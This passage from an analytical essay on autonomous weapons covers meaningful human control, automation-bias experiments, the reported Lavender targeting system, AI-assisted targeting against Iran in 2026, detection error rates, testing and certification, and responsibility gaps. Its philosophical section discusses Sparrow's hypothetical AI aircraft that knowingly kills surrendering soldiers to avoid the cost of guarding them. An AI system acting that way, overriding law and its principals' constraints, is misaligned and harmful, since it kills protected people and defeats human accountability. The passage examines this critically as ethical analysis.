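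In its statement before the adoption, Turkey also denied that the references to control and human judgement create any legal standard beyond existing IHL, according to the United Nations transcript. It read the text as not requiring constant direct control, which does little to weaken the text because Norway and Pakistan, which wanted stronger wording, had accepted the same point. The ICRC told the meeting that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily the weapon itself. Governments still disagree about whether someone must be able to stop or redirect the weapon when the facts change.

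### Tracking and tracing

None of these phrases explains what makes control real. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven give the best-known philosophical answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it would have responded to good reasons to act otherwise and is their own. The paper applies this theory to whole systems of people, machines and procedures, and arrives at two conditions.

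The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against an action, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One test is whether the strike would have stopped if there had been a decisive reason against it. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do, and to accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires anyone to be present at the moment of attack, so a designer can have more control than the person at the console.

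An operator might approve every strike a computer proposes without reading the proposals. If the picture showed a school bus, the operator would approve that too. The approval therefore does not contribute to tracking, and the strikes respond to human reasons only as far as the software does. The operator also fails tracing, because they don't know what is on the screen. A commander who knows that the approvals are worthless, and accepts responsibility for relying on the software alone, might satisfy tracing instead. Because a person still acts before every strike, a government could argue that the weapon falls outside the Geneva characterisation.

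A commander might send a weapon against armoured vehicles in two square kilometres of empty desert for one hour. The attack passes the tracking test if the weapon can detect anything that would change the commander's mind, or if such things are very unlikely to happen there within the hour. If a crew climbed out and surrendered, the attack would fail this test unless the weapon could recognise surrender. The attack passes the tracing test if the commander knows both what the weapon is supposed to do and how it goes wrong. It can pass both tests even though nobody is watching, but this is less likely if the weapon operates for a day instead of an hour.

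An engineer who fixed the weapon's target list two years earlier may understand the software better than anyone, but the list reflects the reasons people had then. If airports in the area have since bought one of the listed radars for civilian traffic, the weapon will still attack it. Unless someone has reviewed the list, tracking fails. Tracing is doubtful too, because the engineer doesn't know the battle and the commander may not understand the software. It is not obvious that their combined knowledge is enough. The engineer may also have accepted responsibility for a component without thinking of it as responsibility for a killing.

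The account leaves several questions open, including how much responsiveness is enough and whose reasons are relevant. A weapon that carried out an order to massacre civilians would track its commander's wishes closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the commander's reasons are not the morally relevant ones, but then their test depends on a prior judgement about what is right. An army could still put the test to practical use by slipping false targets into a review queue and counting how many its reviewers reject. Airports already check screeners in a similar way, by inserting fictional images of weapons into the X-ray pictures they see.

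### Why people approve what the computer proposes

The simplest reason human control can fail is lack of time. Varella records that Human Rights Watch said in the 2025 consultation that the value of a kill switch depends on how much time an operator has to use it. But people also tend to defer to computers even when they have time, a tendency called automation bias.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested this with simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). More than 500 people took part in two experiments. They saw a rapid series of pictures labeled as enemies or civilians, then saw one of the pictures again without its label and had to say which it was. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change the answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed,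 participants changed their answer in most cases, and in about two-thirds of cases in the larger experiment. Because the advice was random, their accuracy fell sharply. Deferring was partly reasonable, since the task was hard and participants did not know the advice was worthless. An operator in a real war may also face a hard task without knowing that the advice is bad.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students did a simulated flight task. All of them had reliable gauges that showed the correct answer, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it noticed the problem 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed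 it about 65 percent of the time.

Knowledge of AI can help people avoid relying too much on its advice, but a little knowledge may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify military aircraft, then showed some of them advice from a human or an AI and let them change their answers. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues suggests that training may not fix the problem. All 44 doctors in the trial, which took place in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those whose AI advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73 percent on diagnosis, compared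 with 85 percent for those whose advice had no deliberate errors.

None of these experiments observed soldiers in combat. Professional targeting staff have more practice than students, and they work under pressure that no laboratory reproduces, so the size of the effect in war is unknown.

Skitka's students had gauges to check, but someone reviewing a proposed target may see only a name, a score and a building on a map. The intercepted calls and location records behind them are in databases that would take hours to examine. A reviewer who sees only the software's output can do little except trust it or reject it. The December 2025 draft called on states to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", without saying how. How much a reviewer can check depends on how many proposals commanders assign per shift and how much of the evidence designers put on the screen.

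### Lavender

The most serious allegations of humans approving attacks as a formality concern a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, a program that Israeli forces used in Gaza. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Early in the war, officers checked a sample by hand and found the list about 90 percent accurate, and the army then allowed staff to rely on it widely. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male.

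If those figures are right, one person working at that speed could have approved the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A 10 percent error rate across the list would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. That figure is calculated from the officers' numbers and is not a count of deaths, since being marked did not mean being killed.

The army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria.

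Some of these claims are better supported than others. The army acknowledges that the database exists. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which The Guardian reported the following year, an Israeli intelligence officer described a machine-learning tool that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021. He stressed that people made the decisions. After the lecture, it is hard to believe a flat denial that the army has had such technology, but the lecture does not show how staff used Lavender after October 2023. The figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10 percent depend on the anonymous officers' testimony. Their account and the army's may be partly compatible, since the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. The army has not released logs showing how long reviewers spent on each name and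 how many they rejected, which would settle much of the dispute.

### The 2026 campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders said their forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, publicly confirmed that his staff were using several advanced AI tools to sift data. He said that work that had taken hours or days now took seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

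The Washington Post went further that month. Citing people familiar with the system, it reported that the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, and Anthropic's language model Claude had together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. This is credible reporting from unnamed sources, but it omits the details most useful for judging human control, namely how many suggestions people rejected and what they checked before accepting the others.

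A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't measure how long people considered each target, because many people work in parallel and planners had chosen many of the targets long before. The number of strikes does show how many targets somebody had to confirm were still valid.

On the first day a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people by Iranian officials' count, most of them children. Critics suggested that AI had picked the target. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and traced the strike to outdated intelligence. The school building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Officials told the newspaper that AI was unlikely to be the cause. If people made the final decision, as Cooper said they always do, they approved the strike without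 catching an entry that was years out of date.

### The case for control before launch

Many militaries conclude that human control of an attack should be judged by what happens before its final moment. A gunner cannot recall an artillery shell but is still considered to control the gun. Germany told the 2025 consultation that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects a target, and Australia agreed that control during selection and attack is not always necessary, according to Varella. France emphasized programming and a mission framework limited in time, space and objectives, but accepted that some situations call for more direct control. Human Rights Watch answered that proportionality has to be judged at the time of a specific attack, because the surroundings change quickly. Each position is reasonable for some weapons. A shell lands before much can change, and a commander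 with good information about an empty area may know more at launch than an operator would learn from a blurred video feed an hour later.

Israel took a broader view in the September debate. According to the United Nations transcript, it wanted the text to focus on whether an attack is lawful, not on how people ensure that it is, and it counted system design as one way of exercising judgement. But a lawful result does not prove that anyone was in control, because a weapon can destroy the right vehicle by luck. An army that looks only at results will learn of a defect after it has killed someone.

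Adding a person at the last step can also make decisions worse. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to help where people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. People overruled good advice and accepted bad advice. Few of the tasks resembled targeting, but the results suggest that adding a human does not always add safety. In some past accidents with air-defence systems, the crew misread correct information.

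The harm a human controller can cause depends on what they are allowed to do. Someone who can only veto attacks cannot cause a wrongful strike that the machine would not have carried out. The worst direct result of a veto is a missed target, which may lead to serious harm if the target is an incoming missile. Someone who can also pick new targets or override an abort can cause additional wrongful strikes.

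Even a veto can do harm indirectly, if designers make the software less strict because they expect a reviewer to catch mistakes. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches a third of the wrong ones. About 67 wrongful strikes go ahead. If the developers then lower the confidence threshold, and 200 of the next 1,000 proposals are wrong, the same reviewer lets about 133 through, more than the 100 that the stricter software would have produced with no reviewer. These numbers are invented, but an army could measure the real ones in exercises by recording what the software proposes, what reviewers reject and which proposals were correct.

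## Whether machines can follow the laws of war, and what tests can show

How much human judgment adds to an attack depends on how well the machine would do alone. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thinks nobody can count on that ever happening. Their dispute predates the Geneva talks, and many later arguments about what autonomous weapons can do repeat parts of it.

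### Arkin and Sharkey

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin compares machines with real soldiers, not ideal ones. He cites a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. About 10 percent of them reported mistreating civilians by needlessly damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17 percent thought all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating someone.

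Arkin argues that a robot need not share the failings behind these numbers. Because it has no life to protect, its designers can make it hold fire until it has identified a target, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot first. It feels no anger, and it need not interpret new information to fit existing beliefs, as people under stress tend to do. It could combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. It could also record how everyone on the battlefield behaves, which might restrain the soldiers around it.

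The survey supports Arkin's view of soldiers, but it is not evidence about machines. It measured soldiers' attitudes and the misconduct they admitted, most of it well short of killing. Some of the advantages he lists don't require autonomy. A pilot who flies a drone from Nevada is in no physical danger, and Arkin notes that abuses have happened with such drones too. Armies also kill civilians for reasons other than fear or anger. His own list of motives includes ethnic cleansing, collective punishment and killing that serves a strategy. He observes that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but a commander may still think that way and give an order that a machine would carry out without a soldier's reluctance.

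Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, answered that robots lack three things they would need to tell combatants from civilians. Their sensors can indicate that something is a human being, but not much more. Programmers have no definition of a civilian that they could code, because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. And robots have no common sense about what is happening in battle. A Harpy, for example, can't tell a radar at an air-defence site from one on the roof of a school. Arkin had designed software to block unlawful attacks, but Sharkey pointed out that it would depend on other systems to identify civilians, and nobody had yet built those systems.

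Sharkey also objects to calling robots ethical or humane. If the law requires a care home's owner to install a thermostat that keeps the residents warm, nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He worries that such words lead officials to credit machines with moral reasoning they don't have.

His point about definitions is much weaker now than it was in 2012. Engineers no longer need to write down what a civilian is, because neural networks learn categories from labelled examples, and current models can often describe what a person in a photograph is wearing, holding and doing. His point about context remains stronger, because a picture of a man with a rifle doesn't show whether he is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding sheep.

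Arkin also makes concessions in a later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He limits his claim to narrow, well-defined situations in wars between states, and expects success "not soon and not easily". He supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, though he adds that armies might have a moral duty to use machines that proved better than soldiers. Sharkey wants a ban but concedes that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind about the technology. By this point they mainly disagreed about whether to ban a weapon that does not yet work well enough but might one day spare civilians.

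### Tanks, surrenders and civilian lives

Some decisions in war have factually correct answers. *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'*, a 2017 World Economic Forum article, gives the example of whether someone is holding a rifle or a rake. Other decisions, such as how many civilian deaths an attack can justify, require judgement. The main legal duties involve both fact and judgement, to different degrees.

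Recognising a tank is mostly a factual task. Tanks have distinctive shapes, hardly any civilians drive them, and a tester can check the software's answer against the truth. Context still matters a little, because many towns in eastern Europe display an old Soviet tank on a plinth, and software that goes by shape alone would flag those too.

Recognising surrender is harder. The laws of war protect surrendering or badly wounded fighters from attack only while they do not fight on or try to escape. Software could learn to recognise a white flag or raised hands, but a wounded man lying still beside his rifle may look just like a man waiting in ambush. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) argues that telling them apart requires reading intentions from tone of voice, facial expression and body language, which people can do because they identify with other people. Arkin agrees that the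 problem is unsolved. But soldiers under fire also make this mistake, and an artillery shell cannot detect surrender at all, so a fair comparison depends on what the machine would replace.

Software can get a good average score without ever recognising surrender. If one fighter in 200 is surrendering, software that labels every fighter as not surrendering is still right about 99.5 percent of them. Testers therefore have to test recognition of surrender separately, with many examples of people surrendering in different ways.

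Designers could make a weapon stop attacking whenever someone might be surrendering. Arkin's argument is strongest here, because if the surrender is fake, the army loses only a machine. But enemy soldiers might then learn to raise their hands whenever a drone appeared, and commanders would want less cautious software.

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least harm, and the US military already has software for this. In his example, such software might reduce the deaths at a school near the target from 200 children to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all when 50 children would die. The usual legal standard is what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone could program a machine to apply it in situations nobody foresaw.

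Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that laboratory tests for proportionality would be very difficult to develop because it depends so much on the wider military situation (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Testers know whether a target is a tank, but experienced commanders may disagree about whether an attack is proportionate, so a test could only measure how often the software agrees with a chosen panel of commanders.

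An army can avoid giving software this judgement. A commander might decide in advance that destroying a certain launcher justifies no risk to civilians, so the software would only have to detect whether anyone is nearby. That is much easier, but a camera can't see people inside a building, and the launcher's military value may change after the weapon takes off.

### Why half the flags can be wrong

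Even for tanks, a detector with a low error rate can be wrong about most of what it flags. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets. It correctly flags 95 of the targets (95 percent) and wrongly flags 99 of the other 9,900 objects (1 percent). About 51 percent of its flags (99 of 194) are therefore false positives, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it classifies about 99 percent of all objects correctly.

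In general, if a fraction p of the objects are lawful targets, the software detects a fraction d of them and wrongly flags a fraction f of the rest, the share of its flags that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + dp].

The table keeps the same software (d = 0.95, f = 0.01) and changes only the place where the army uses it.

| Lawful targets among the objects | Correct flags per 10,000 objects | Wrong flags per 10,000 objects | Share of flags that are wrong |
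|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |

If an army confines the weapon to a closed military zone where half the vehicles are enemy armour, about one in 100 of its flags will be wrong. On a public road, more than half may be wrong, even with the same software. To tell how often the weapon will be wrong, a commander needs to know the mix of vehicles in the area as well as the detection rate and the false-positive rate.

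Restricting the setting can also lower f, because fewer of the remaining objects look like targets. But Human Rights Watch argues that armies rarely keep to such restrictions once they have a weapon. Supporters of cluster munitions described lawful attacks on isolated targets in empty deserts, but armies then used the munitions in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

Another remedy is to require a second detector to flag the same object before the weapon attacks. If the second detector had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, the wrong flags in the original example would fall from 99 to about one, while the correct flags would fall only from 95 to 90. This works much less well if both detectors use the same camera or were trained on the same pictures, because they will often make the same mistakes.

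### Machine perception in late 2026

The error rates in that example are invented. Researchers have recently measured how reliably real models interpret images, though mostly outside weapons. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. On that measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2, which ranked ninth, scored 93.4 percent on a single try and 73.7 percent on the stricter measure.

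Some of this drop occurs because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole group. But the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, made few random errors. It answered 97.8 percent of questions correctly on one try and 97.9 percent correctly on at least one of four tries, so when it was wrong, it was nearly always wrong every time. If a weapon's software behaved like this, having it check the same picture again before firing would catch almost none of its mistakes.

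Misreading pictures caused about 73 percent of the 18 models' wrong answers. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent). The models also repeatedly struggled with partly hidden objects. These shares are approximate because another AI model sorted the errors. Extra reasoning did little for vision. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reduced its consistency score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. A weapon that must hold fire when civilians are near a target would need to count people and judge where they are, even when walls or vehicles partly hide them.

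Still, a general benchmark is weak evidence about a weapon. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models should do better on ordinary pictures. The people who tried out the final questions averaged 90.8 percent, less than the best models. But nobody was trying to fool the software. The best models are also large and run in data centres, while a small drone has to use software that fits on its own processor. Training that software for a single task helps, but small general models did badly in the test. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 69 percent on a single try and 19 percent on consistency. The benchmark also counts all errors equally, though striking an ambulance is a very different mistake from missing a tank.

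In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of publicly available detection software on footage of people and vehicles from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. Most of the researchers work for European defence companies and research institutes. For small objects seen from the air, no detector scored above 10 out of 100 on a standard measure that combines missed objects, false alarms and how precisely each object is located. Some errors were harmless, such as an outline that left out a tank's gun barrel. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the results from the air but made them worse at ground level. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Even a perfect score would not have shown that the software could distinguish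 military targets from civilian ones, because the test put tanks and civilian vans in a single class, "vehicle".

Training on military images doesn't solve the problem if the enemy then changes what its vehicles look like, a deliberate form of distribution shift. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. It scored 86.6 out of 100 on new pictures of uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the pictures were close-ups in which a person could easily see the vehicle, so the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. That matters when one side drives German Leopard 2 tanks and the other Russian T-90s, both of which were in the test. Adding computer-generated pictures of camouflage to the training set raised the score to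 69.9, recovering a little under half of the loss. However, an army may not know which kinds of camouflage to expect, as the researchers did.

Test conditions can change which software performs best. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for finding landmines in pictures from drones and ground robots, detectors ranked differently in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and larger versions were not consistently more robust. An army that tests detectors only in familiar conditions might therefore choose one that is not the best in unfamiliar conditions.

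Besides hiding, opponents can deceive a weapon's software. Russell told the Lords committee that researchers had put barely noticeable markings on a plastic turtle so that software classified it as a rifle. A cruder method is to use decoys, such as an inflatable tank that may cost much less than the missile that destroys it. Striking a decoy harms nobody if no one is nearby. Disguising real targets is worse for civilians. If soldiers learn that a weapon never attacks ambulances, some will travel in them, even though the law forbids it. The other side then has a reason to make its software less careful about ambulances.

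### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a weapon passes n tests without failure. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for p at the value that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A weapon with a failure rate above this limit would pass all n tests less than 5 percent of the time.

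By this rule, 300 trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 percent, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. If the weapon fails once, reaching that same limit takes about 47,000 trials. In the base-rate example, where one object in 100 was a lawful target, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000 for 99 percent of the flags to be right.

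The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use. Liezenga's team had 3,316 frames of video. If a detector had made no mistakes, counting each frame as a trial would give an upper limit of about 0.1 percent on its error rate. But the frames came from only 80 videos, and neighbouring frames show much the same scene. If each video counts as one trial, the limit is nearly 4 percent. Even that is too optimistic for a weapon meant to work anywhere, since all the footage came from two places.

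Simulation can provide many trials cheaply. Russell recommended very large, realistic simulations with "red teams", whose job is to put the software in difficult situations. The results apply only to the simulated world, so engineers still have to show that the weapon makes the same mistakes in the real world.

An enemy undermines the calculation, and more trials of the same sort can't fix this. Suppose the software fails only when it sees a paint pattern found on one vehicle in 100,000. It has about a 75 percent chance of passing 30,000 random trials. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, raising the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 100 percent. The test result was correct, but only for conditions in which nobody was looking for the fault. Sharkey made this objection to the American policy on autonomous weapons, asking how anyone could fully test a system against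 "adaptive, unpredictable enemies".

Software updates cause a more routine problem, because the 30,000 trials apply only to the version that engineers tested. If they retrain it to recognise a new type of camouflage, its responses to other objects may change too. Strictly, the count then goes back to zero, so an army that updates its software every month would need 360,000 clean trials a year. Engineers can easily rerun old recordings, but if they keep adjusting the software until it passes the same ones, a pass becomes weaker evidence that it will handle new scenes. If the enemy changes tactics every few weeks, an army may have to choose between well-tested but outdated software and an update it has barely tested.

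### Weapons reviews and certification

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but has conducted formal reviews since 1947. In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, described the process as "internal introspection, not external inspection". The reviews rely on governments' good faith, and nobody can oblige a government to publish the results.

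This arrangement suits bullets better than autonomous weapons. A bullet that causes needless suffering does so wherever soldiers fire it. An autonomous weapon running the same software can be acceptable in a closed military zone and indiscriminate on a public road, and updates can change how it behaves. A useful approval would therefore have to specify the place, the types of target and the software version. A conscientious army could do this in private, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had.

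Test results can also change a commander's legal position. Russell argued that a commander who launches a weapon known to be unable to tell targets from civilians has deliberately chosen an indiscriminate weapon, whereas one who attacks a wedding by mistake may have acted in good faith. That gives armies a reason to test thoroughly, but also a reason to avoid tests that might show a weapon is indiscriminate.

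Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, wants much stricter checks to replace the demand for meaningful human control. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she describes two disasters in which people were in control. In 1994 American fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse, but the maps were faulty and the review process missed the mistake.

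Cummings concludes that the last moments before a strike are a bad time to rely on human judgement, because people are short of time and information. She thinks human control is most meaningful earlier, when people decide what to attack and under what conditions. She proposes certification at two levels. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Manufacturers and armed forces would certify, after rigorous testing to international standards, that the weapon resists hacking and can identify such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

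By her account, the Tomahawk cruise missile already meets the standard for fixed, well-mapped targets, which it finds without machine learning by matching the scene to a digital map. Weapons that search for moving targets did not meet it in 2019. She wrote that computer vision was too unreliable and that engineers did not know how to test it for errors, so people had to stay in control of such attacks for the time being. Her practical conclusion then was close to that of campaigners for the weapons that worry them most. Computer vision has improved a great deal since, but her point about testing still applies. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, a 2026 analysis from the Geneva security institute GCSP, also recommends rigorous testing and governance over a ban. It describes generative AI as highly unsuitable for weapons because its behaviour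 is too unpredictable.

The main objection to certification follows from Human Rights Watch's point that people must judge proportionality at the time of a specific attack. Certification can establish that a weapon recognises tanks, but not that destroying a particular tank in a future attack will justify the harm to people nearby. Cummings can reply that a pilot with seconds to decide may not judge this well either. This is a good argument about pilots, but it is weaker when the decision falls to a drone operator who has ten minutes and a clear picture.

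The embassy bombing is an awkward example for her proposal. A certified weapon would have hit the embassy just as precisely, because officials had approved the wrong building. She answers that it was at least clear who was accountable. "Better than a human" is also hard to measure. Testers would need to know how often pilots misidentify targets in comparable conditions, and a weapon could make fewer errors than pilots on average while misidentifying surrendering people much more often. Every copy of a program also has the same fault, whereas a pilot's mistake usually affects one attack.

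Certification and human control can be combined. *The End of the Loop*, by DiNapoli (2026), still argues for meaningful human control, but other American proposals from the same year put more weight on testing. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress for a certification framework and at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. Five seconds is a quarter of the time that one Israeli officer described spending on each name from Lavender. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from June, would require the Pentagon's director of operational testing to certify any weapon that can select and attack targets without human supervision before the armed forces receive it. Each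 review would include an independent red team that tries to manipulate the weapon under realistic conditions.

A certificate is worth little if the body that issues it can't withhold it. The same month, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported that President Trump had updated Directive 3000.09. In his memorandum, he called for "rigorous oversight" of military AI but did not specify who would provide it. One critic quoted in the article warned that the executive branch can waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress. A statute would be harder to waive, but the testing director who signed the certificates would still work for the Pentagon.

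## Who answers for a killing, and whether a machine may decide one

Two objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if testing showed that they almost never hit the wrong target. One is that when such a weapon does kill the wrong person, there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible for the death, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The other is that a machine should not decide to kill anyone, even an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully kill.

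### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, gave the best-known version of the responsibility objection in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not misread the scene. It knows the soldiers are surrendering and kills them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues in five steps that nobody can fairly face one here:

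1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander can't, because the machine chose the target, and the commander's orders influenced that choice without determining it.
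4. The machine can't, because nobody can punish it. Punishment has to make the offender suffer, in a way that other people could feel sorry about.
5. So armies may not use such machines.

Sparrow defends the opening premise as a matter of respect. If nobody can answer for killing our enemies, he writes, we treat them "like vermin". He adds that the families of the dead have a claim to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically make it impossible to find anyone responsible. He thinks anti-personnel mines have the same defect.

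Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. He accepts that a commander can answer for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, like an artillery shell that lands off target, and he puts the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that class. By that reasoning, the people who launch a Harpy can answer for it. His concern is a future machine with something like aims of its own, which he compares to a child soldier. Nobody else would control its choices, but it would not be the kind of being anyone could blame.

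In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Michael Robillard rejects this middle category as incoherent, because the machine would have to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. That reason seems insufficient, since ten-year-olds make genuine decisions for which they are not fully responsible.

*Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, disputes the premise about punishment. But Human Rights Watch expects that altering the software of a "convicted" robot would not satisfy people who want retribution. Sparrow also points out that a machine that could suffer in the way punishment requires would have moral claims of its own, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would no longer spare anyone.

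### Whether the commander can answer

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that the comparison with child soldiers counts against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around Uganda and sent them to kill. The children could make some decisions for themselves, but nobody excuses Kony for that reason. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to perform it, as when a parent hands a learner driver the keys and stays at home. On this view, an officer who sends out a half-competent machine must answer for what it does.

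This reply works for machines that people know to be unreliable. It is less useful if the weapon has passed every reasonable test, because sending it out may then not be negligent. Himmelreich's reply in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) also covers this case. He counts a commander as controlling an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would happen if the commander gave an order and would not happen otherwise. A commander who tells a drone to patrol a region and attack lawful targets does not control whether it bombs a particular column, because in slightly different circumstances the same order would have led to another target or to none. But the commander does control whether there is a risk of such a bombing, since without the order there would be no patrol.

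Himmelreich describes a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer can't control which one dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. People with good intentions also have to answer for risks. Suppose the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a rescuer die. The leader owes people an explanation, and perhaps an apology, even if the order was reasonable. Himmelreich separates this duty to answer from blame, which depends partly on what the leader knew and whether the leader was reckless.

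Himmelreich describes a limited kind of control. The commander controls whether the weapon bombs some target or none, which is close to controlling whether it is sent out at all, and Sparrow never denied that commanders have that control. If two commanders send identical drones on identical patrols and only one drone kills surrendering soldiers, both commanders took the same risk, and it is unclear why one should have more to answer for. A bereaved family may want more than an explanation of why the risk seemed acceptable, but they would get much the same from an officer whose artillery shell went astray, and Sparrow accepts that as enough. Himmelreich's reply is convincing if the commander understood the risk and had a real choice about taking it, which is close to what the tracing condition requires.

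### Deaths that are nobody's fault

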